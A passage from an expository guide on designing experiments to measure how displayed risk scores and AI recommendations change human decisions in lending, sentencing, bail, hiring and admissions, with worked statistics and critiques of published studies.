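The quantity of interest is a difference of differences. With R for the refusal rate,

[R(letter, score) − R(no letter, score)] − [R(letter, no score) − R(no letter, no score)]
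= (43 − 48) − (35 − 50) = 10 points.

The letter prevents 15 refusals in every hundred when officers have no score and only 5 when they have one. Regrouping the same four numbers gives (43 − 35) − (48 − 50) = 10, which means that showing the score raises refusals by 8 points for applicants with a letter and lowers them by 2 for the others. The data don't favour either description.

If the model does receive the fact, the tester has to decide whether the displayed output should change with it. In the earlier example, officers rated the applicants with one and three missed payments 10 points apart when they saw no score, 14 points apart when they saw the true scores, and 8 points apart when both files displayed a score of 32. The difference of differences is therefore 4 if the score changes with the record and −2 if it stays fixed. The first figure includes the effect of the missed payments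 through the model, so only the second shows whether officers give the missed payments themselves more or less weight.

Officers should arguably give missed payments less separate weight once they have a score that includes them. But the letter, like the interview in the earlier calculation, should change the odds of default by the same factor with or without the score, if we again assume independence.

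Percentage points can mislead when the two arms have very different refusal rates. If the displayed scores were low, officers might refuse 20% of applicants without a letter and 12% of those with one. The letter would then lower refusals by 8 points, compared with 15 in the arm without a score, but it would multiply the odds of refusal by almost the same factor in both arms (about 0.55 with a score and 0.54 without). The score would therefore weaken the letter's effect in percentage points but hardly change it in odds. If a fact raises refusals in one arm and lowers them in the other, the reversal appears on both scales.

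The design also needs a lot of people. To detect the 10-point difference of differences with 80% power when each officer sees one file, the number per cell is

n = 7.85 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.48 × 0.52 + 0.43 × 0.57) / 0.10² ≈ 763,

or more than 3,000 officers altogether. An ordinary 10-point difference between two versions of a file needed 706. Officers can judge several files each to reduce the number, but each should stay in one arm, since someone who has just seen a series of scores may go on guessing them.

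### Judges and a defendant's wealth

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, used this design with 340 judges who had sentencing experience. Each judge read one of four versions of a drug case, assigned at random, and sentenced the defendant to probation, jail or prison. The versions varied only the defendant's wealth and whether the file included risk assessment information. The poor defendant was a casual construction worker who had dropped out of high school, and the affluent one a computer technician with a degree. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice decision making*, which quotes the article at length, gives the probabilities of a jail or prison sentence:

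| | Poor defendant | Affluent defendant | Effect of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% | −13.7 points |
| Risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% | +16.8 points |

The difference of differences is 30.5 points. Averaged over the two defendants, the probability is about 53% with or without the risk information, because the opposite effects cancel out.

Skeem and colleagues explain the reversal by pointing out that a sentencing judge has to weigh both how much the defendant is to blame for the crime and how likely he is to commit another. (In a survey they cite, eight in ten judges thought that both should count.) Poverty lowers the blame, because hardship partly explains the offence, but it raises the perceived risk. Judges without risk information may have treated the poor defendant's circumstances as a partial excuse. Risk information may have led judges to treat the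 same circumstances as a sign that he would reoffend. Skeem and colleagues also suggest that stereotypes made identical risk scores look more alarming for the poor defendant.

If a quarter of the judges read each version, the 30.5-point difference has a standard error of about 10.7 points and a 95% interval from roughly 9.5 to 51.5. The risk information very probably changed the effect of poverty, but by an uncertain amount. The evidence for a reversal is weaker, since the same rough calculation gives an interval from −28.6 to 1.2 for the effect of poverty without risk information. Judges who saw no risk information may not have favoured the poor man at all. Skeem and colleagues had also tentatively expected no interaction, which is a good reason to replicate the study.

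Each judge saw only one case, so the experiment can't show whether any individual judge would have reversed, or how many did not respond to the information at all. It also used only one offence and one level of risk, moderate to high, so it can't separate the effect of being reminded about risk from the effect of learning that this man's risk was fairly high. Education and occupation changed together, so a judge who spared the technician might have been thinking of his wealth or of the steady job he would lose. Skeem and colleagues deliberately chose a case in which either probation or prison would be defensible, and they warn that the effects are probably smaller in court, where judges have fuller files and meet the people involved.

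### More concern about risk, or a higher estimate of it

A judge who sentences the poor man more harshly after seeing risk information may care more about risk than before, or may care the same amount but think the man is more dangerous. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that comparing sentences can't distinguish these explanations, because it doesn't measure how risky the judges thought the defendant was.

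Their own experiment supplied one. They analysed the answers of 2,140 American online workers, 1,040 of whom considered whether to detain defendants before trial and 1,100 whether to grant government loans for home improvements. About half saw a model's predicted probability of a bad outcome, rounded to the nearest 10%, with no recommendation attached. About three-quarters of the participants made yes-or-no decisions about 30 people each. The rest made no decisions and estimated the risk for 40 people each. Green and Chen kept the tasks separate because asking somebody to estimate risk would draw attention to it even in the arm without a score. They used the average estimate from one group as a stand-in for what the other group believed about the same defendant or applicant, and fitted

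log-odds of detention or rejection = a + b × perceived risk + c × score shown + d × (perceived risk × score shown).

A positive d means people give each point of perceived risk more weight when they have a score. If d is zero and c is positive, they give each point the same weight but are stricter at every level of risk.

The score had different effects in the two settings. For defendants, each additional 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. Displaying the score lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 points at a perceived risk of 30% and raised it by 8.7 points at 60%. For loans, the weight on perceived risk hardly changed, but the odds of rejection roughly doubled at every level of risk. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection without the score and an 18.8% chance with it. So only the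 pretrial participants changed the weight they gave to risk, while the loan participants applied a lower threshold for rejection.

#### What the headline percentages measure

According to the abstract, these shifts increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9% and reduced government aid by 8.3%. Both figures are percentage points and come from simulations that compare how participants behaved with how they would have behaved if the score had changed their estimates of risk but not how they used those estimates. In the simulations, the change in how participants used risk reduced detention by 3.0 points for Black defendants and 4.9 points for white defendants, which widened the gap between their detention rates from 5.6 to 7.5 points. It also raised loan rejections from 14.9% to 23.2%.

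The fall of 8.3 points in loans was not observed in the participants' actual decisions. Their rejection rate was 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The finding is that rejections did not fall even though the score cut the average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3%. People who used risk as before would have approved many more applicants.

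That inference is valid only if the people who made decisions lowered their estimates as much as the people who made predictions. Only the people who made predictions earned a bonus for accuracy. If the decision-makers paid less attention to the score, their perceived risk fell less than Green and Chen assumed, and their inattention would look like caution in the regression. Someone who aimed to reject the worst fifth of applicants would also look more cautious once every estimate dropped. The pretrial result seems less exposed to this problem because the score lowered the average perceived risk of defendants by only 1.6 points.

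Asking people whether they had become more concerned about risk would not have revealed any of this, because in both settings participants who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

### Race and the influence of a score

An earlier experiment, Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked whether a score has the same influence on judgments about Black and white defendants. The participants were 554 online workers, who each estimated the chance that 25 real defendants would miss their trial or commit a crime if released. One group saw a model's score and the other did not. For each defendant, the influence of the score was

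influence = (t − c) / (r − c),

where r is the score and t and c are the average estimates of people who did and did not see it. This is the weight of advice computed for groups instead of individuals.

When the score was lower than the estimate people made without it, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants. When the score was higher, and so worse for the defendant, people moved further towards it if the defendant was Black (an influence of 0.68) than if the defendant was white (0.54; p = 0.02).

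The difference is smaller when measured in points of risk. Scores above people's own estimates raised the average estimate by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a difference of 1.2 points (p = 0.076). Green and Chen also report a stronger result (p = 0.003), but that test assumes the predictions are independent, although each participant made 25. The ratio may also exaggerate the contrast, because these scores were on average only 11 points above people's own estimates.

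The defendants were real, so they differed in more than race. Black defendants had more previous arrests and convictions on average. In a regression that adjusted for these, the score still had more influence for Black defendants when it was higher, but a regression can adjust only for facts in the data, so this is weaker evidence than matched pairs would give. In the same regression, high scores had more influence for defendants with more previous convictions. Green and Chen suspect that people counted the convictions twice, since the model had already used them.

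Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, looked for the racial difference again with 531 online workers and cases of offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania. They found that the score had about the same influence for both races. However, they had decided beforehand to count only p-values below 0.001 as significant, and they reported only whether each result met that threshold. Green and Chen's p-value of 0.02 would not have met it either. The later study doesn't support Green and Chen's finding, but it contradicts it less clearly than "we were not able to replicate" suggests.

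### Seeing the case before the score

Fogliato and colleagues also varied when participants saw a model's estimate of the probability that an offender would be rearrested. After 14 practice cases, everyone assessed 25 offenders with the model's estimate. One group of 260 people saw the estimate together with the case description. The other group, of 271 people, gave their own answer first, then saw the estimate and could revise their answer.

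Psychologists would expect the first group to end up closer to the model. People who start from a number they have been given tend to adjust too little, which is known as anchoring. The reverse happened:

| | Average distance from the model's estimate |
|---|---|
| Own estimate, before seeing the model's | 18.8 points |
| Same people, after revising | 13.3 points |
| People who saw both together | 16.1 points |

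Asking people a second time may itself suggest that they should change their answer. Seeing their own number next to the model's also makes it easy to choose a number halfway between them, and 11% of the people who answered first did this every time. Answering first made no difference to people's accuracy or to how often their yes-or-no predictions matched the model's.

This complicates the advice to collect an officer's own rating first. In the apartment experiments, doing so seemed to help people notice an absurd price. Here it brought people closer to the model on ordinary cases. The two results are compatible, but they mean that the order is part of what a test measures, so the loan tester should use the bank's order. If officers who see the score rate each applicant twice, officers who don't see it also need a second look at the file. Otherwise the second look could alter the effect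 of the letter, and the tester would attribute the change to the score.

### Recommendations that depend on race

Language models increasingly supply recommendations in hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner, with recommendations from simulated language models. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and the researchers varied how strongly the recommendations favoured one race.

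The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one, but favoured whichever group the AI favoured when it was moderately biased. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that participants followed the AI's preference up to 90% of the time, and that the effect was strongest for high-status jobs. When the AI was severely biased, even people who rated it as poor or unimportant shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions. It is doubtful that the participants were recruiters, despite TechRepublic's headline, because the researchers call them only "human subjects" in their own account, Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*.

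Race had no effect on choices without the AI and a large effect with it, so the difference of differences is large. This does not show that the AI made participants give more weight to race, because the recommendation changed with the candidate's race. A participant who never noticed race and accepted every recommendation would have produced the same pattern. The effect of race with the AI is a total response, like the 14-point difference between loan applicants with their true scores. To measure the weight on race itself, a study would have to hold the recommendation fixed and test, for example, whether participants chose a recommended Black candidate as often as a recommended white one.

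The remedy for a biased workforce depends on how the bias arose, though the employer may not care about the cause. Training people to examine their own prejudices will do little if they are just accepting the model's recommendation.

The equal qualifications also make the AI's influence look stronger than it would often be in real hiring. When two candidates are equally good, a participant loses nothing by following the AI and can't tell from any single choice that it is biased. The experiment shows how people respond to a biased tie-breaker. Having the AI prefer a clearly worse candidate would be a harder test of the participants' independence.

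### Do models make people attend more to risk?

The evidence for a general shift towards risk comes mainly from the sentencing judges and the pretrial participants. Green and Chen also mention an experiment in which 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence, and a low-risk one a shorter sentence, when they saw a risk assessment. Anyone who already cared about risk would do the same on learning how risky each defendant was, so the result doesn't show that the students came to give risk more weight.

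When participants in Fogliato and colleagues' study first gave a yes-or-no answer that disagreed with the model's, they switched to the model's answer in 49.8% of cases where it implied rearrest and 14.8% where it implied none. This difference may reflect a low threshold for predicting rearrest rather than added caution, since many participants were already predicting rearrest for offenders whose chances they put well below 50%. They saw the model's probability and not its yes-or-no answer, so a figure of 40% could have seemed to confirm a prediction of rearrest. Having the model's estimate made no substantial difference to how participants turned their own probabilities into yes-or-no answers.

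The last finding isn't strong evidence against a shift, because a person who only predicts rearrest has nothing to weigh against risk, while a judge deciding a sentence does. A one-step increase in the gravity of the offence went with 63% higher odds of incarceration in the Pennsylvania court records, but only 5% higher odds that a participant would predict rearrest. A risk score might make a judge give gravity less weight, but it could hardly have that effect on participants who gave gravity almost no weight to begin with.

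This also makes the results from experts and laypeople hard to compare. The judges sentenced one defendant each, while Fogliato and colleagues' participants made dozens of assessments, spending a median of 10 seconds on each. The risk information left the judges' average severity unchanged but reversed the effect of poverty. It led laypeople in the pretrial experiment to detain 2.4 percentage points fewer defendants and made them more sensitive to differences in risk. None of these studies gave the same cases to both groups, so the different results could come from the tasks. Green and Chen defend the use of laypeople by citing research in which judges and financial professionals are subject to framing effects much as other people are, and some field studies of judges report widening racial gaps similar to the ones they found. But they also cite evidence that experts use algorithmic forecasts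 less than laypeople do, which would tend to make any shift smaller.

The evidence supports the narrower claim that displaying a score can change how much other facts in the file affect decisions, and that the direction of the change depends on the setting. Risk influenced decisions more strongly in one of Green and Chen's two settings, and the explanation for the judges' reversal is still a plausible guess.

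A third arm would help to test this guess. Some officers would receive files with no score but with an opening sentence asking them to consider the risk of default. Suppose the letter prevents 15 refusals in every hundred in the plain files, 6 in the files with the reminder and 5 in the files with a score. Attention to risk would then account for most of the change, and the bank could expect other prompts about risk to have a similar effect. If the letter still prevented 15 refusals with the reminder, the cause would have to be the score itself, perhaps because officers believe it already reflects everything in the letter. Telling them that the model never receives the letter would be a simple way to check.

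## What answers to hypothetical cases say about real decisions

When an officer refuses an invented applicant, no real person is denied a loan. The tests so far can show how officers respond to invented files, but the bank wants to know how they respond to real ones. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would do in an imagined situation and what they do in a real one. If this bias is large, the test has little external validity, meaning its results don't hold in the setting the tester cares about.

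### What an invented case leaves out

Teppei Yamamoto, a political scientist who has compared survey answers with real votes, told MIT News that real decisions involve things that surveys leave out. For a loan officer who uses a model, these include consequences, time pressure, information from outside the file, colleagues, and experience of how the model has performed. Most of the directions of bias suggested below are reasoned guesses, not measurements.

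An officer who overrides the model and approves a loan that defaults may have to explain the decision, while one who followed the model can cite the score. Fear of blame should therefore make officers follow the model more closely at work than in a test. But officers also have less reason to read carefully in a test, because their answers have no consequences. Some may use the score as a shortcut, which would exaggerate its influence. Others may approve everybody, which would hide the influence of every fact in the file. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* cites a psychological theory that intentions predict behaviour less well when the personal risk is high, so there is more reason to doubt test answers if officers can lose a bonus over bad loans.

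People judging hypothetical cases usually have no other cases waiting, but the American social workers that Grimon and Mills (2026) studied in *Better Together?* have only minutes to decide whether to investigate a report of child abuse or neglect. People in a hurry have less time to form their own view, and the pathology experts in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure. A test without time pressure therefore probably understates the score's influence on real decisions.

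An officer may meet a real applicant and learn things that aren't in the file. With an invented applicant, the officer has only the file to weigh against the model's score, so the test probably overstates how much the score influences real decisions. In the earlier example, an officer whose errors were twice as large as the model's should have given the model a weight of 0.8. If an interview made the officer as accurate as the model, the right weight would be 0.5.

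College advisers seem to use such outside information often. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of 5,269 meetings between students and five advisers at Georgia State University, in a programme that included algorithmic alerts. The researchers tested whether the advisers' interventions were still related to students' results after accounting for the facts available to an algorithm. They estimate that about two in three interventions plausibly drew on context the algorithm lacked, such as money troubles. Passing the test is necessary for expert use of such context but doesn't prove it.

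Testing officers without their colleagues could bias the result in either direction. The test overstates the score's influence if a colleague would have mentioned something that contradicts the score. It understates that influence if officers need a manager's approval to override the model in real decisions but not in the test.

Officers also learn from experience whether to trust a model. According to Lee and colleagues, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia used risk scores less over time, so a test soon after a model is introduced could overstate its lasting influence. If the model has a good record, officers could instead come to rely on it more, and an early test could understate its influence. Loan officers find out when an applicant with a low risk score defaults, but never whether an applicant they refused because of a high score would have repaid. They might therefore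 learn to distrust low scores while still trusting high ones. A test that introduces officers to a new model would not show this change.

### Comparing answers with behaviour

Some Swiss municipalities used to hold referendums on individual immigrants' citizenship applications. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and voted by secret ballot. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, used these votes to check the answers people give about invented applicants. They surveyed 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities, describing the invented applicants with essentially the same facts as the leaflets, including country of origin, education and language skills. They could then compare each fact's effect in the survey with its effect in the votes.

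In the referendums, rejection rates were 15 to 19 percentage points higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for similar applicants from the Netherlands. The other facts mattered much less. In the survey, each participant completed ten tasks in one of five formats. The table shows how far the 21 estimated effects were from those in the votes, in percentage points:

| Format | Average difference | Largest difference | Participants who accepted everyone |
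|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table, a decision on each | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants in a table, forced to choose one | 4 | 21 | – |
| Two applicants in short texts, a decision on each | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One applicant in a short text | 4 | 17 | 72% |

The single short text looked most like the real leaflets, but participants' answers to it showed no significant effect of origin. Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that participants paid less attention when they saw one applicant at a time. Participants who accept every applicant show no response to any fact. If 72% of participants do this, the other 28% would have to respond by about 60 points to produce an average effect of 17 points.

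This complicates the advice to keep the two versions of a loan file apart. But each Swiss pair showed two different applicants with randomly drawn facts, so no single difference stood out as it would in a matched pair. The loan tester can still separate the two versions and check attention another way, by counting the officers who give every file the same answer.

The choice of participants mattered even more than the format. When students and staff at a university in Zurich took the forced-choice version, their answers showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants, and one effect differed by 28 points from the effect in the votes. A bank that tests students instead of loan officers could be misled just as badly.

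The survey also predicted overall rejection rates poorly. Even the most accurate format implied a rate of 21%, but the rate in the referendums was 37%. A tester can therefore trust the difference between two refusal rates more than the rates themselves. The survey was run more than ten years after the last of these referendums, so changes in opinion could explain part of the gap, though other surveys suggest that attitudes to immigration had stayed fairly stable.

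#### Doctors and actors

Medical researchers can compare doctors' answers to written cases with what doctors do when they see standardized patients, who are actors trained to present a particular illness. The actors arrive unannounced and afterwards record what the doctor did. *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000) used three methods to measure how 20 doctors handled eight cases. The doctors met 76.2% of the criteria for good care when they saw the actors, 71.0% when they answered matching written cases and 65.6% according to their medical records.

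John Peabody led a larger study with 116 doctors. They scored 73% on actors' visits, 68% on written cases and 63% on visit records, according to UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004). *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes*, the paper on the study, reports a 95% interval of 72.1% to 73.4% for the actors' visits, so the 5-point shortfall on the written cases is unlikely to be chance. In both studies, the written cases came closer to the doctors' practice than the records of real visits did. A bank's past files have a similar weakness to those records, since they contain only what officers wrote down.

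The doctors in the larger study did somewhat better in real visits than on the computer, but they knew that an actor might appear during the year, which may have made them more thorough. By contrast, *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* cites growing evidence that doctors do less with real patients than they say they would, and concludes that written cases measure knowledge better than they measure practice. Practice can fall far short of guidelines. When actors posing as patients with diabetes visited clinics in rural China, clinicians carried out about 5 of the 29 recommended questions and examinations, according to *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*. *Surveys in clinical research* reports that most evidence supporting clinical vignettes comes from low-risk conditions, so it may not apply to emergencies.

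The medical studies compared doctors' average performance. Similar averages don't show that doctors would respond in the same way to a single changed fact, which is what the Swiss study tested among voters. Neither the voters nor the doctors saw a model's output, so these comparisons can validate only the link from fact to decision. They don't show whether a displayed score has the same influence on real and invented cases.

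### Two scores for real applicants

The admissions experiment used real applications to test whether a model's output affects decisions. Lee and colleagues trained one model on applicants from the 2020–21 cycle and another on those applicants plus the previous year's. Both models used the same kinds of information, including grades, essays and activities, but not standardized admission test scores or recommendation letters. They scored 86.9 and 87.8 on a common measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Neither model was clearly preferable, because the older data could have made the second less suited to the new applicants.

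The officers didn't know which model the random draw had chosen for each application. The scores from 1 to 10 were deciles, which divide applicants, ranked by their predicted chance of admission, into ten groups of roughly equal size. The models gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants (73.2%). Officers admitted about 4.4% of these applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one, a difference of 0.42 percentage points with a standard error of 0.33. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions largely did not depend on which score they saw.

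That conclusion needs two qualifications. The first is that the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.23 to 1.07 percentage points, and the upper end is about a fifth of the overall admission rate of 5.44%.

The other is that the scores were often close together. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, the average gap was about two deciles, and 72% of the gaps were one or two deciles. If the true effect of a two-decile gap were 1.07 points and grew in proportion to the gap, moving an applicant from the lowest decile to the highest would add almost 5 points to the chance of admission, nearly as much as the overall admission rate. The data are therefore compatible with a large influence over the full range of scores.

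Lee and colleagues looked for stronger effects where the models disagreed more, but their table of these results seems to contain an error. For applicants to whom the first model gave the higher score, the estimates for individual gaps have the wrong sign. With a gap of three deciles, for example, officers admitted 5.31% of these applicants when they saw the higher score and 1.57% when they saw the lower, yet the table lists the effect as −3.74 points. Correcting the signs and combining both groups of applicants gives:

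| Gap between the scores | Applicants | Effect of showing the higher score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 decile | 6,375 | −0.5 points | 0.5 |
| 2 deciles | 3,880 | +1.3 points | 0.7 |
| 3 deciles | 2,213 | +2.4 points | 0.7 |
| 4 deciles | 1,156 | +0.4 points | 1.1 |
| 5 deciles | 462 | −4.3 points | 1.5 |
| 6 deciles | 164 | +1.2 points | 2.1 |

If officers gave the score a steady weight, the effect should keep growing with the gap. It grows until the gap reaches three deciles, then shrinks and reverses, although the estimate for five deciles depends on only 12 admissions. Lee and colleagues are therefore right that the results show no consistent pattern. But the estimate for three deciles is more than three standard errors from zero, which is hard to attribute to chance even with six comparisons, so there is more doubt about their overall conclusion than the original table suggests.

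The average effect was −0.5 points among applicants who had a score of 9 or 10 from at least one model, and who therefore had a more realistic chance of admission. So the weak overall result doesn't seem to come only from including applicants with little chance of admission.

Even an effect of exactly zero could mean either that the officers gave the score little weight or that they took it seriously but treated small differences as unimportant. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had few large differences in score. Invented applications could help, because a tester can show the same file with a score of 2 or 9 without harming anyone's chances.

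### Other evidence from the field

Lee and colleagues gave every officer a score for every applicant and varied its value. Most of the other field studies compared decisions made with and without a model's output. The average decision can be the same with and without the output even if people respond strongly to each score, as with the loan officers, whose mean rating was 38 either way.

The main field studies varied different things. The descriptions of the studies by De-Arteaga and colleagues and by Stevenson and Doleac come mainly from Lee and colleagues. The bail result comes from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the trial that Imai and colleagues had first reported.

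| Study | Decision | What varied | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Screening calls about child welfare | Value, through errors in the scores | Workers followed the recommendation less often when the score was wrong |
| Imai and colleagues | Bail | Presence, by case number | The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 points more often when it was on display |
| Stevenson and Doleac | Felony sentencing | Presence, when Virginia introduced scores, and value around a cutoff | Higher scores led to longer sentences |
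| Grimon and Mills | Investigating reports of child abuse or neglect | Presence, at random | Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21% |

The workers in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study overrode wrong scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval. This is good evidence that they did not follow the model mechanically, but weaker evidence that they noticed the errors, because a worker who never looked at the score would also disagree with it more often when it was wrong. The errors were also not assigned at random, so the cases with wrong scores may have differed in other ways.

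The bail trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit money to be released. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to recommend for or against cash bail. The judge disagreed with the tool in slightly more than 30% of cases. Showing the recommendation increased agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, but did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. This is compatible with the earlier finding of little overall impact. A judge who becomes stricter in some cases and more lenient in others can agree with the tool more often and still set cash bail at about the same rate. Only one judge took part, so other judges might respond differently.

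Stevenson and Doleac's study is harder to classify. Lee and colleagues describe it as a study of the introduction of risk scores, which is a change in whether the model's output is present. Grimon and Mills place it among studies that measure effects at a cutoff. Those studies compare people just above and just below the cutoff, who are nearly alike but receive different classifications. The comparison isolates the effect of the output's value, but only for people near the cutoff.

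In a trial with 4,681 cases, Grimon and Mills gave teams of about five social workers access to a model in randomly selected cases. The model displayed a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. Teams could choose whether to look at the score, and did so in at least 73% of decisions when it was available. Injuries fell when teams had access, although they investigated about as many families overall and did not investigate more of the children with high scores.

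The teams' notes suggest that the model drew their attention to facts the model itself did not use, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. A test that counted only how often the teams agreed with the score would not have detected this benefit. The difference-of-differences test with the explanatory letter could detect a similar change among loan officers. But the social workers discussed each case together, which a test of officers working alone would not reproduce.

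### How the number of scores can change the response

A tester can also alter officers' behaviour by choosing how many files display a score. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, propose a model in which a judge who often sees a score gets used to following it, while one who sees it only occasionally tends to ignore it for the sake of consistency. In their simplest version,

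responsiveness = b + a × (share of earlier cases with a score),

where responsiveness is the probability that the judge follows a recommendation they would otherwise have rejected. The constant b is the judge's starting responsiveness, and a measures how strongly exposure increases it.

Suppose that b is 0.2 and a is 0.4 for every loan officer, and that the model would refuse 10 percentage points more applicants than the officers would on their own. If each officer sees a score on half of the files, their responsiveness settles at 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, and scores raise refusals by 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. If half of the officers instead see a score on every file and the rest see none, the officers who see scores have a responsiveness of 0.6, and the effect is 6 points. Both tests use the same number of scores, but if the bank plans to show scores on every file, the first test would underestimate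 the effect by a third.

Raji and Liu also consider a judge who can act on only so many warnings. Responsiveness then falls as the share of cases with a high-risk output rises:

responsiveness = b − a × (share of earlier cases with a high-risk output on display).

If b is 0.5, a is 0.4 and half of the model's outputs are high risk, officers who see a score on half of the files have a responsiveness of 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4. For officers who see a score on every file, it is 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. The effect is now 4 points in the mixed test and 3 under full use, so the mixed test overestimates the effect under full use. A tester therefore can't correct for exposure without knowing which kind of response the officers have.

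In a third version, responsiveness falls as people see the model make mistakes. Invented applicants have no outcomes, so officers in a test can notice a mistake only if an output looks wrong on its face. In a crossed design, half of the files show scores the model would not give, and officers who notice this may come to distrust all the scores. Their measured response could then fall over the session for a reason unrelated to the real model.

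The support for these equations is still mostly theoretical. Raji and Liu applied them to data from the bail trial and found that dividing the cases differently among simulated judges could change the estimated effect by up to ten times for some groups. But the simulated judges were built to follow the equations, so the result shows how much exposure could matter but doesn't show that real judges respond to it.

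Imai and colleagues found no significant sign that showing a score in one case affected decisions in others. Raji and Liu argue that Imai and colleagues' test could not have detected this kind of exposure effect. The test reshuffled the order of the cases but kept the share with a score the same, and in the model the effect depends on that share. The judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases, so the trial offers no comparison with a judge who saw it every time.

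A tester can look for exposure effects by randomly assigning officers to see a score on a quarter, half or all of their files, then comparing how they respond on the same set of test files. This takes more officers than varying the scores within each officer's session, because differences in how strict officers are no longer cancel out. Varying an output's value instead of its presence has the further advantage of avoiding exposure effects. In the admissions experiment, for example, every application had a score whichever model the draw selected.

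Being observed can also change people's behaviour. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Quality of Care in 6 Countries of Eastern Europe* mentions that clinicians act differently when watched, though recent research suggests this effect may fade. Someone testing loan decisions could repeat the session some weeks later to see whether the response to the score has changed.

### Invented cases, a field experiment or both

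Invented cases are the better choice for learning how officers use a model. The tester can show the same score on a good and a bad record, include rare combinations of facts and plant errors without risking anyone's loan. Invented cases also work before the bank starts using a model, when there are no real decisions made with it to study. The results can identify faults to fix, such as officers counting missed payments twice, even if the size of the effect in real decisions remains uncertain.

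The bank needs a field experiment to learn how many real applicants a model affects, or whether its influence lasts. Only real loans can show whether decisions improve. If the bank already has two equally defensible models, it can copy the admissions experiment and randomly choose which score officers see, but it should first consider how this could harm applicants. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their design had real consequences for applicants whose displayed score was the lower of the two. These consequences would probably be larger in a bank that expects officers to follow the score.

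The experiment may also take a long time. Detecting a rise in refusals from 30% to 35% requires about 2,740 applicants, by the earlier calculation. If the loan team decides 2,000 applications a month and the models differ enough to matter for a fifth of them, the experiment gains 400 useful cases a month and takes about seven months. The bank would need far longer to learn which of those loans default.

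A bank that can run both a test with invented files and a field experiment should use the same score differences in each. Suppose the two models often give scores of 32 and 44 to the same real applicant. The tester can invent files that resemble those applicants' files, show them to the same officers with one score or the other, and compare the effect with that in real applications. If the higher score raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points in the invented files and by 9 in the real ones, the tester has some reason to trust the invented files on questions the field experiment can't answer, such as what officers would do if the scores were 32 and 67.

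If the score's effect is 10 points in the invented files and 3 points at work, multiplying every result from the invented files by 0.3 would be a mistake. The interview, which the invented files lack, might reduce the influence of the score at work but increase that of the explanatory letter, because the officer can ask about the letter. The tester could add an interview transcript to some of the invented files. If the effect of the score then fell from 10 points towards 3, the lack of outside information would be a likely cause of the difference. If it stayed at 10, the tester could try a realistic time limit or let officers discuss the files with a colleague.
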